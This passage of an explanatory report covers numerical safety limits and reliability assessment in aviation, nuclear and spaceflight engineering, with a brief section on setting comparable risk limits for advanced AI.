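| Accidental nuclear detonation, after an accident | 10⁻⁶ | Accident |

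An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the combined limit for all its systems has a 3 × 10⁻⁴ chance per year of a catastrophic system failure. That is three times the yearly chance of core damage allowed for an existing reactor, even though aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure is 100,000 times smaller than the 10⁻⁴ for core damage.

### Dividing a requirement between two systems

Regulators and designers can also split a requirement between systems that do the same job. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the protection system's required probability of failure on demand as 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times stricter than the most demanding end of SIL 4. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the requirement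 for the software-based primary system as only 10⁻³.

If the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000, its backup must fail on no more than one in 10,000 of those occasions to keep the overall probability of failure at or below 10⁻⁷ per demand. Dividing the requirement this way makes the software engineers' target 10,000 times less strict, but it is valid only to the extent that the two systems fail independently.

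Canada's requirements, as described in Gordon and colleagues' survey, are more cautious on this point. Each safety system's probability of failing on demand must be below 1 in 1,000, and the probability that the reactor fails to shut down must be below 1 in 100,000. If two independent shutdown systems each failed on 1 demand in 1,000, both would fail on 1 in a million, so the 1 in 100,000 limit leaves some room for failures that affect both.

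Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of the UK EPR, a newer reactor design then proposed for Britain, had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand. They found it discouraging that the requirement had become 100 times stricter in 20 years without matching progress in engineers' ability to check it. If the reactor needed its protection once a year, 10⁻⁹ would allow one failure in a billion years. The difference between this and Sizewell B's one failure in ten million years appears only in the analysis, because nobody would notice it by watching reactors.

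### Comparison with risks people already run

The most common reason for choosing a particular number in these regimes is that a new risk should be small compared with the risks people already run. The aviation chain began from existing accident rates, and the Commission's 1986 policy makes the comparison explicit. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of a prompt death from all other accidents. Gordon and colleagues give the usual numerical equivalent as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which implies that other accidents kill about one American in 2,000 each year.

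The choice of 0.1% was a judgment. The Commission thought it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, but conceded that a larger added risk would not necessarily be significant. Others made the same kind of comparison and proposed different limits. In 1981, the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed a limit of 10⁻⁵ per year for an individual. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 10⁻⁴, 200 times the figure the United States uses now, arguing that people normally accept that much risk in routine living.

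In 1955 the Army tried to set a tolerable risk for accidental nuclear explosions by relating them to the rate and size of the disasters the country already experienced. Its study influenced a 1957 report on acceptable probabilities from Sandia, a weapons laboratory, but that report criticized converting ordinary disasters into equivalent nuclear accidents because doing so ignores how the public would react. A flood and an accidental nuclear explosion that killed the same number of people would have different consequences for the country.

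Such comparisons also tend to consider only the risk to each individual. The Commission's advisory committee pointed out that the cancer goal, which limits the added risk to people living near a plant, is really a goal for individual risk because it doesn't account for how many people an accident would affect. A reactor near a city can meet it as easily as one near a village. And if 1,000 new technologies each added 0.1% to the risk of accidental death, that risk would double even though each technology had met its goal.

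### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators set two levels for the annual risk of death to a person living off-site. The Basic Safety Level is 10⁻⁴, which new nuclear sites should at least meet. The Basic Safety Objective is 10⁻⁶, and below it the regulator generally stops spending effort on further improvements. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means making improvements until the next one would cost far too much for the safety it adds.

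This requires putting a price on safety, at least implicitly. In 1980, the American advisory committee proposed $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death averted. Suppose that a reactor has a 10⁻⁵ chance per year of an accident that would cause 1,000 early deaths. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.4, so a modification that eliminated the risk of this accident would be worth $2 million.

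An advantage of this approach is that a plant still has to make cheap improvements after it meets its limit. But which improvements it has to make depends on the probability and the price, and both are disputable. By 1986 the same advisory committee was worried that cost-benefit analysis would become the main factor in safety decisions, and the NRC dropped its numerical cost-benefit criterion from the final policy.

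### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Individual risk does not reflect the size of an accident, so some regulators add a curve that relates the number of deaths to the allowed frequency. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested an early version in 1967, which measured harm by the amount of radioactive iodine released. On a proportional curve, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the expected number of deaths per year is the same for every size of accident. A steeper curve expresses risk aversion, meaning that one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

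The Dutch rule limits the probability of an accident that kills n people to 10⁻³/n² per year, for n above 10. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for 100 deaths and 10⁻⁹ for 1,000, so the expected number of deaths allowed per year falls tenfold when the accident is ten times larger. British regulators give figures only for 100 deaths, with a level of 10⁻⁵ per year and an objective of 10⁻⁷. The Dutch limit for 100 deaths equals the British objective and is 100 times stricter than the British level.

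The American committee proposed only slight risk aversion, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, to give the industry an incentive to reduce the potential for catastrophe. The coefficient is an exponent on the number of deaths, so 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000, and the modification in the earlier example becomes worth $8 million instead of $2 million.

A limit stricter than proportionality has decent reasons behind it. A large accident does harm that a count of deaths leaves out, such as the loss of farmland or an aquifer. The committee discussed this harm but could not turn it into a goal. The Commission worried that severe core damage would erode public confidence and destabilise the whole industry, even if nobody outside the plant was hurt. Estimates for very large accidents are also usually the least reliable, so a stricter limit gives some protection against a bad model.

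The main objection to risk aversion is that it leads to more deaths. If a regulator will pay four times as much to prevent a death in a large accident as in a small one, moving some of the money to small accidents would save more people. It is also difficult to explain to the victims of small accidents why their deaths count for less. On this view, lost farmland and public panic should enter the calculation as separate costs, where people can argue about their size, instead of being hidden in an exponent. Separate costs seem better where they can be estimated, but they are less helpful for accidents so large that nobody knows what the indirect effects would be, which are the accidents for which the exponent matters most.

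### When the loss could be everyone

These regulators all wrote their rules for losses smaller than the end of civilization or human extinction. Applying the rules to the deaths of all 8 billion people shows how much they depend on the losses being smaller.

| Rule, stretched far beyond its purpose | Implied limit on extinction, per year |
| --- | --- |
| British level for individual risk | 10⁻⁴ |
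| British objective for individual risk | 10⁻⁶ |
| British level for 100 deaths, scaled in proportion | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Dutch rule for group risk | about 10⁻²³ |

The answers differ by a factor of more than a billion billion. The first would permit about a 1% chance of extinction per century, because each person's risk would still be within what is tolerated for someone living near a nuclear site. The last is too small to be meaningful. Individual and group limits complement each other for ordinary accidents, and a plant can reasonably meet both, but the tolerable risk of extinction depends almost entirely on which limit is used.

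At $5 million per death, reducing the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives a year and be worth $40 billion. The world could conceivably spend that much, but with any risk aversion the figure quickly exceeds what it could pay.

There is also no accident record to start from. Aviation regulators could look up how often airliners crashed, but humanity has never gone extinct, and its record would look the same whether it had been safe or lucky, because only survivors can check it. Nuclear regulators once had a milder version of this problem. Until the mid-1970s they had no method for estimating the probability of a reactor accident, so they assumed that bad accidents would happen and relied on strong containment and remote sites to limit the harm. This approach works only if people can be outside the area an accident affects.

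Averages also lose much of their meaning when the failure could end civilization, because there is only one. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour corresponds to an expected number of crashes across a fleet, and the rest of the fleet keeps flying. Someone also has to decide whether the limit on total risk covers a year, a century or all future time, because a steady risk of 10⁻⁶ per year adds up to about 1% over 10,000 years.

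People also disagree about who should be counted, and regulators can't settle this with accident statistics. Ordinary safety goals count people who are alive and exposed. If people who would otherwise be born later also count, extinction is a far greater loss than 8 billion deaths. If the future would hold 1,000 times as many people as are alive today, a limit that tightens in proportion to the lives lost would have to be about 1,000 times stricter. Someone who thinks people can't be wronged by never existing would reject any such adjustment.

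### Numerical limits for AI

Yao proposes nine nines of reliability per decision for advanced AI, or a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹. The same limit per year would be far stricter. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second could then average only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ catastrophes per decision.

A yearly limit of 10⁻⁹ can be loosely justified. If natural hazards carry a one in a million chance per year of ending humanity, the American rule that a new technology should add no more than 0.1% to existing risks would yield 10⁻⁹. But the limit would have to cover every AI system in the world together. Aviation regulators could divide their limit among an assumed 100 failure conditions because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole aircraft. No company is responsible for all AI, and each developer's share would depend on how many others there were.

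A more basic objection is that a limit on the risk from AI alone may limit the wrong quantity. If advanced AI would prevent pandemics or wars that might otherwise destroy civilization, refusing it could leave people in more danger. Reactor policy has a precedent for comparing risks this way, since the Commission wants the risks of nuclear power to be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. But the argument depends on accurate estimates, and the people who expect the largest benefits from AI are often the ones building it. The argument also supports waiting if a delay would make AI much safer while the other dangers stayed small.

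A number would also not be enough by itself. The FAA uses 10⁻⁹ alongside a ban on catastrophic single failures, and it doesn't let either replace engineering judgment. An AI regulator who copied the number without a similar ban would be copying the part of aviation's method with the least evidence behind it.

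## Redundancy and the limits of what it buys

Early airliners had to meet a "single fault" criterion, under which no single failure could be catastrophic, but aviation regulators did not yet have a number for acceptable risk. The FAA began attaching probabilities to system failures only in 1982, after designers had added so many critical functions that FAA engineers needed a way to judge whether the backups were adequate. Both requirements push designers towards redundancy, which can turn two fairly reliable channels into a very reliable system, as long as the channels don't fail together.

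### The ban on catastrophic single failures

Under the ban on catastrophic single failures, a manufacturer has to assume that any one part or connection will fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and show that the result is not catastrophic. Even a valve with a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour is not exempt. A catastrophe must therefore require at least two failures, and the probability of that combination must also meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

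The FAA treats a set of failures as one failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If a bursting pressure vessel could cut two hydraulic lines at once, losing both lines counts as a single failure, so the second line doesn't help satisfy the ban on catastrophic single failures. The manufacturer has to move one of the lines or shield it.

The exceptions are narrow. The FAA will disregard a failure so physically implausible that no experienced engineer would expect it, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies. A single failure can also be acceptable if it is dangerous only in extremely rare conditions. For example, losing the fire protection in a cargo hold is catastrophic only if there is a fire, and the FAA puts the chance of a cargo fire at 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. A manufacturer may therefore install one fire protection system without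 a backup, provided that it fails no more often than the limit for "major" failures, about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Separate rules cover bursting engine rotors and the airframe. A wing has no backup, so engineers rely on strength margins and on finding cracks before they grow too long.

Regulators both ban single failures that would be catastrophic and set a maximum failure rate, because each rule makes up for a weakness in the other. With only the maximum rate, a manufacturer could defend a single critical part by calculating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and nobody could check the claim, since such a part would fail once in a billion hours on average. A channel that fails once in 100,000 hours is much easier to check, because a fleet will see about ten failures in a million hours. If a catastrophe would require two such channels to fail, the main remaining doubt is whether they fail independently.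 With only the ban, two channels that each failed on one flight in 100 would be acceptable, although both would fail on about one flight in 10,000.

Neither requirement helps much if the manufacturer underestimates how serious a failure is. The ban covers only failures that someone has recognised as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a flight-control function that contributed to two crashes acted on readings from a single sensor.

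### Failure tolerance in crewed spacecraft

NASA's *Single Failure Tolerance* similarly requires spacecraft that carry people to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. It also warns that redundancy alone does not meet the intent of the rule. If a critical system fails because of conditions nobody anticipated, an identical backup will probably face the same conditions and fail too.

Backups offer more protection when they work differently from the main system. The Soyuz capsule can still come down on a ballistic path if it loses its main attitude control during re-entry. It also carries a second parachute, and the crew wear pressure suits in case the cabin leaks. A suit has almost nothing in common with the cabin wall, so few causes could make both fail. But even very different backups can share a weak point. NASA gives the example of backup systems whose power cables all run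 through one conduit, so a single cut would disable them all.

NASA exempts the primary structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurised lines, as long as engineers control the danger with approved standards and margins. For other hazards, a project can get an exemption if NASA's independent technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center agree. This gives managers more discretion than the FAA's exceptions, probably because a spacecraft has little mass and volume to spare for backups.

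Under the rule, a spacecraft with no backup for its software still counts as failure tolerant if its computers can restart before a failure becomes catastrophic. In some phases of flight, which NASA calls "blackout zones", they can't restart soon enough. The project then has to ask NASA to accept the risk separately for each hazard.

### Fail-safe design

Fail-safe design assumes that parts will fail and arranges the system so that the result is tolerable. Redundancy is only one of eleven techniques the FAA lists for this. Others include separating systems so that damage doesn't spread, warning the crew, making it possible to check a part's condition, and designing parts to break in the least harmful way. The FAA considers a single technique seldom adequate.

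The simplest fail-safe systems go into a safe state on their own. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut releases the rods and stops the chain reaction. But the designers have to choose the right state. In the English chemical plant that Leveson described, holding every control in place was the wrong choice.

Whether there is a safe state also affects how many channels a system needs. If two computers calculate the same command and get different answers, comparing them shows that one computer is wrong, but not which one. A factory machine can stop, so two computers are enough. An airliner has to keep flying, so it needs either a third computer to outvote the faulty one or a reliable way for a computer to detect its own faults. If a machine stops at every disagreement, a fault in either computer stops it, so false alarms are about twice as common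 as with one computer. In a factory, a needless stop mostly wastes money, but needlessly shutting down an aircraft engine can be dangerous.

Aircraft designers therefore aim for a degraded state in which the crew can still fly and land. Reaching that state takes time and correct information. The FAA requires warnings to come early enough for the airplane and its crew to prevent the catastrophe, and it does not let manufacturers substitute crew procedures for adequate design.

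### Hidden failures

Suppose an airplane needs at least one of two channels, and each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. On a 10-hour flight, each has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing. If the failures are independent and both channels work at take-off, the probability that both fail during the flight is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. This is 10,000 times less likely than the failure of a single channel, and it averages 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is the limit for a catastrophic failure.

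The assumption that both channels work at take-off is easy to overlook. A latent failure is one that is neither detected nor announced when it happens, and backups are especially prone to latent failures because nobody is using them. If a failure in one of the two channels can go unnoticed until an inspection every 1,000 hours, that channel has a 1% chance of having failed by the end of the period, and an average chance of about 0.5% over the whole period. The chance that both channels are out of action on a given flight is then about 0.5% × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times higher than if both were known to work at take-off.

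Until September 2024, American rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an airplane that could fly with a hidden failure and be one more failure away from catastrophe. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed this. It cites accidents and incidents that happened partly because design standards did too little to control hidden failures. European regulators had adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

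Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures wherever practical, for example by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. If they can't eliminate one, they have to shorten the time it can stay hidden. The FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the longest hidden time is at most 1/1000. It allows exceptions when meeting this limit would force mechanics to do complicated work beside the runway, where they are more likely to make mistakes than in a workshop.

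The requirements are stricter when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer first has to show that more fault tolerance would be impractical. The pair then has to pass three numerical tests:

- The probability that the hidden failure is present must be at most 1/1000.
- Once it is present, the chance of the remaining failure must be about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
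- The whole catastrophic condition must still meet the limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A pair of failures that barely passed the first two tests would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour and fail the third. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1/1000, the visible one can occur at most about once in a million hours. In the two-channel example, the visible channel fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, so the hidden failure's probability can be at most 10⁻⁴. A channel that fails once in 100,000 hours reaches that probability after 10 hours, so mechanics or an automatic test would have to check it after every flight.

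The FAA works through an example with flights of 2.5 hours. Three of its pairs show why multiplying the two probabilities isn't enough.

| Visible failure, per hour | Probability of hidden failure | Both, per flight | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails: the hidden failure is too likely |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: the visible failure is too likely |
| 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Passes |

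Each of the three pairs has a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. But with the first pair, up to one airplane in 250 could be flying without its backup, and its passengers' safety would depend entirely on the estimate of 10⁻⁷ for the working part being right. If that estimate were 100 times too low, the pair would be far over the limit. The tests on the separate failures limit how much can depend on one very small estimate.

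### Common-cause failures

Two channels that both work at take-off can still fail from the same cause. The FAA's examples include a local fire, leaking fluid, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and a maintenance mistake. Manufacturers look for such causes in three ways. They check each zone of the airplane for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby, trace the effects of outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several channels at once.

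The simplest way to put common causes into the calculation is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable every channel, while the rest are independent. If each channel has a probability q of failing during a flight, the probability that both fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose 5% of failures have a common cause and q is 10⁻⁴, as in the two-channel example. The common-cause term is 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the independent term is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The total is about 500 times the 10⁻⁸ calculated for full independence, and nearly all of it comes from common-cause failures.

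| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both channels fail in one flight | Improvement over one channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 900 times |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 100 times |
| 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 times |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |

A second channel can make the system at most about 1/β times more reliable, however reliable the individual channels are. A third channel adds little. With β at 5%, it reduces the independent term from about 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻¹², but the common-cause term stays at 5 × 10⁻⁶. At that point, moving the channels further apart improves reliability more than adding another.

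The same formula gives a rough idea of how cautious a regulator is. Two Canadian reactor shutdown systems that each just met the individual limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands would meet the joint limit of 1 in 100,000 only if no more than about 0.9% of their failures had a common cause. Sizewell B's divided target requires even greater independence.

The model's weak point is β. Engineers estimate it from records of similar equipment or from checklists that score how well a design separates its channels, and a small error in the estimate has a large effect. Raising β from 1% to 5% makes the system five times more dangerous, even though each channel is as reliable as before. The model is also crude for three or more channels, because it assumes that a common cause always disables all of them.

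### Three versions of a program

Separation protects reasonably well against broken electronic parts. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that computers fail independently if they have separate casings and power supplies, electrical isolation, and enough shielding from their surroundings. Separation doesn't protect against a fault in software that all the computers share. In 1981, a crew in the Shuttle simulator saw all four primary computers freeze together. NASA calls this kind of failure the most insidious because every copy of the program encounters the same unexpected condition, so voting among the computers can't isolate a faulty one.

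An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that run once a second and each fail on one run in a million. The system fails if at least two versions give wrong answers on the same run. There are three possible pairs, so if the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At 3,600 runs an hour, this comes to about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

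Without independence, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 0.54% per hour. It would be zero if no two versions ever failed on the same run. The maximum is half of the versions' combined failure probability, 3 × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 or about 1.1%, because a system failure requires two versions to give wrong answers on the same run. This maximum is 500,000 times the figure for independent versions, and higher than the 0.36% for a single version running alone.

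So an engineer can infer very little about the system from the reliability of each version. The engineer also needs to know how often two versions fail together, which can't be calculated from their individual reliabilities. If two versions fail on the same run, the system fails, so if the system has to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair of versions must fail together less often than that. Butler and Finelli point out that showing this directly is as hard as showing that a single program is that reliable.

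### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran each one on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two such versions would have failed together on about one in two million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicted, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

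Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, objecting that the programmers were students and that the experiment lacked precautions a serious N-version project would take to keep teams from making related mistakes. Knight and Leveson replied that they had set out to test the assumption of independence, not to measure how well the best possible N-version project would do.

The reply seems right about what the experiment shows. Professional teams with better methods might make fewer mistakes in common, so the experiment can't show how strongly the failures of industrial programs are correlated. But anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities of two versions assumes that the versions fail independently, and in this experiment they clearly did not. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding.

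A more serious limitation of all such experiments is that researchers have to observe joint failures to learn about them, so they can only study systems that fail fairly often. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If the versions are independent, two of them fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, a 100-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of producing none, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. The system would then be over 300 times less reliable than they calculated. Experiments can therefore refute independence for unreliable programs but can't establish it for extremely reliable ones.

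Using different versions can still improve reliability. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that voting among three versions brought considerable benefits on average even in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They also cite flight-control and railway signalling systems that use different versions and have been very reliable over long periods of service. But an engineer can't calculate in advance how large the benefit will be for a particular system.

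### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained mathematically in 1985 why programs written by separate teams can fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and any programmer is likely to get the hard ones wrong. The programs can therefore fail on the same inputs even if the teams make their mistakes independently.

Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure probability of an average program. For a given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ², so over all inputs

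chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure that an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, so the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, while each of the remaining 1% causes 7% of programs to fail. The average program then fails on 0.07% of inputs, the same rate as in the Knight–Leveson experiment. The probability that two programs both fail is 1% × 7% × 7%, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is 100 times what it would be if failures were independent, but still only about a fourteenth of the failure rate of a single program.

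Having two teams use very different methods might help, because the inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula is then replaced by the covariance between the two teams' difficulties. This can be small or even negative, and if it is negative, the programs could in principle fail together less often than independent ones. But to choose such methods, an engineer would have to know which inputs are hard for each, and anyone who knew that could probably fix the programs instead. Shared difficulties are also a concern when one AI model checks another's work.

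### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplying two small probabilities is valid. Channel A is an ordinary complex program that will sometimes fail. Channel B does only the essential job and is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail. In the basic case, either channel alone can put the system into a safe state, as when a reactor has two systems that can each shut it down.

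The two numbers to multiply are the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B is not perfect:

chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Burns and Littlewood stress that two ordinary channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 don't justify the same claim.

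The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance of a system failure is no greater than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is settled when its engineers finish it and doesn't change from one demand to the next. A hard demand makes A, or an imperfect B, more likely to fail, but it can't make B imperfect. An assessor who knows the probability that A fails and the probability that B is imperfect can therefore multiply them. The result is a cautious upper limit on the chance of a system failure, because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

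The limit of one in a million applies to the next demand only. Over a long life, the safety of the pair depends almost entirely on the chance that B is perfect, as it does for any design that may be either perfect or flawed. The chance of any system failure in 10,000 demands is at most one in 1,000, which is lower than the 1% obtained by multiplying one in a million by 10,000.

A harder problem is that nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be related. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the engineers understood the requirements correctly. If they did, A fails on one demand in 10,000, and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, A fails on one demand in 100, and B is certainly imperfect. A's average failure probability is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and B's average chance of being imperfect is about 1.1%. Multiplying these averages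 gives about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities within each case before averaging, and gives about 10⁻⁴, 46 times larger.

The original result removes the need to know how often the two channels fail on the same demand, but one mistaken belief could still lie behind both estimates. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat this as a separate problem that the result leaves open.

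Burns and Littlewood argue that the doubts can also be independent in one special case, when the question is whether a control computer finishes its tasks on time. Engineers estimate the timing of channel A by running it, recording the longest times and adding a margin. For channel B, they calculate an upper limit from mathematical models of the program and the processor. This limit can be far above any observed time, so B needs plenty of spare capacity, which it can have because it runs only the critical tasks. If A misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and the analysis of B has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both channels miss the same deadline at most once in a million hours on average.

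Such different methods would plausibly go wrong for different reasons, though even a mathematical analysis can rest on a wrong figure in the processor's manual. The argument is harder to extend from timing to what the programs do, because both channels have to follow the same requirements for the critical tasks. Even for timing, Burns and Littlewood have to assume that the deadlines are right. If the requirements allowed a flight computer too long to respond, both channels could meet every deadline and the airplane could still become unstable.

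## Why testing cannot show the highest reliabilities

To calculate how often two channels fail together, an engineer first needs to know how often each one fails. Running a system and counting its failures works if it fails once in 1,000 hours, but if it is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, the test would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system with a constant failure rate λ runs for t hours. The chance that it never fails is e^(−λt), which is small if λ is large, so a clean run is evidence against high failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers have to run the system for so long that a system with a rate of p would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

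e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the time rises to about 4.6/p. The rule also applies to standby systems, counting demands instead of hours.

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one unit running nonstop | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 4,600 |
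| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 4.6 billion |

A fleet accumulates hours faster than a single aircraft, but 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still need 1,000 years to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, puts the flying time of all the world's civil jets at about 50 million hours a year. Even if every jet carried the same system, the demonstration would take 60 years.

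These times assume no failures. If the system fails once and engineers leave it unchanged, the time needed for 95% confidence rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If they repair it, it is strictly a new system, and the count starts again.

Adding up the operating hours of many copies can also mislead. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on 29 February 2020. A thousand copies started on the same date would run for a total of 35 million hours without failing, and then all fail on that same day.

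### Life tests and reliability growth

Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take if it ran until the first failure. Their limit on the probability of failure, 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so a system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
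| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. A single failure is also very weak evidence about the mean time to failure, because with a constant failure rate, one system in ten fails before it reaches about a tenth of that mean.

Developers normally test a program by running it until it fails, fixing the bug and running it again, and the time between failures tends to increase. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and uses it to estimate the failure rate after the latest fix. If the curve stayed accurate when extrapolated well beyond the data, developers could predict a very low failure rate without testing long enough to observe it.

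Butler and Finelli used data from six programs in an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan to estimate how long it would take to debug a program to the required reliability. One of the programs failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix and on 0.077% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cuts the failure rate by a factor of about four, so the program would need 23 fixes to reach 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, the limit for a system with 10 inputs a second. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

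Even these figures are probably optimistic. Most of the first program's improvement came from its early fixes, and the last three together cut the failure rate by a factor of only 3.4. Yet the fitted curve predicts that one more fix would cut it by a factor of 12.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so developers fix them early. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In a command and control system they analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only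 once in 5,000 years of running.

Most growth models also assume that every fix works. A bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, with no limit to how much worse. The only way to be confident that a fix hasn't done this is to run the system for a long time without failures, and for the highest reliabilities that run would be impractically long.

### What a clean record predicts

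The 95% confidence level in the rule of three means that a system with a failure rate at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular system will keep working. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a prior, which states how likely each failure rate was before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test result.

Littlewood and Strigini wanted a prior that would represent ignorance, and chose one that gives every failure rate from zero to infinity the same weight. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

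t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have a 99% chance of it surviving the next 1,000 hours, testers would first need to see it run for 99,000 hours without failing.

The flat prior is improper, meaning that its weights add up to infinity instead of 1. It treats a rate between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 failures per hour as just as likely as a rate between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is "rather unrealistic". It also gives no special weight to the possibility that the program has no faults, which many developers hope to achieve.

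They therefore repeated the calculation for an assessor with real prior beliefs. The program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points. The other priors they tried required even more initial confidence.

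### Evidence from outside the test

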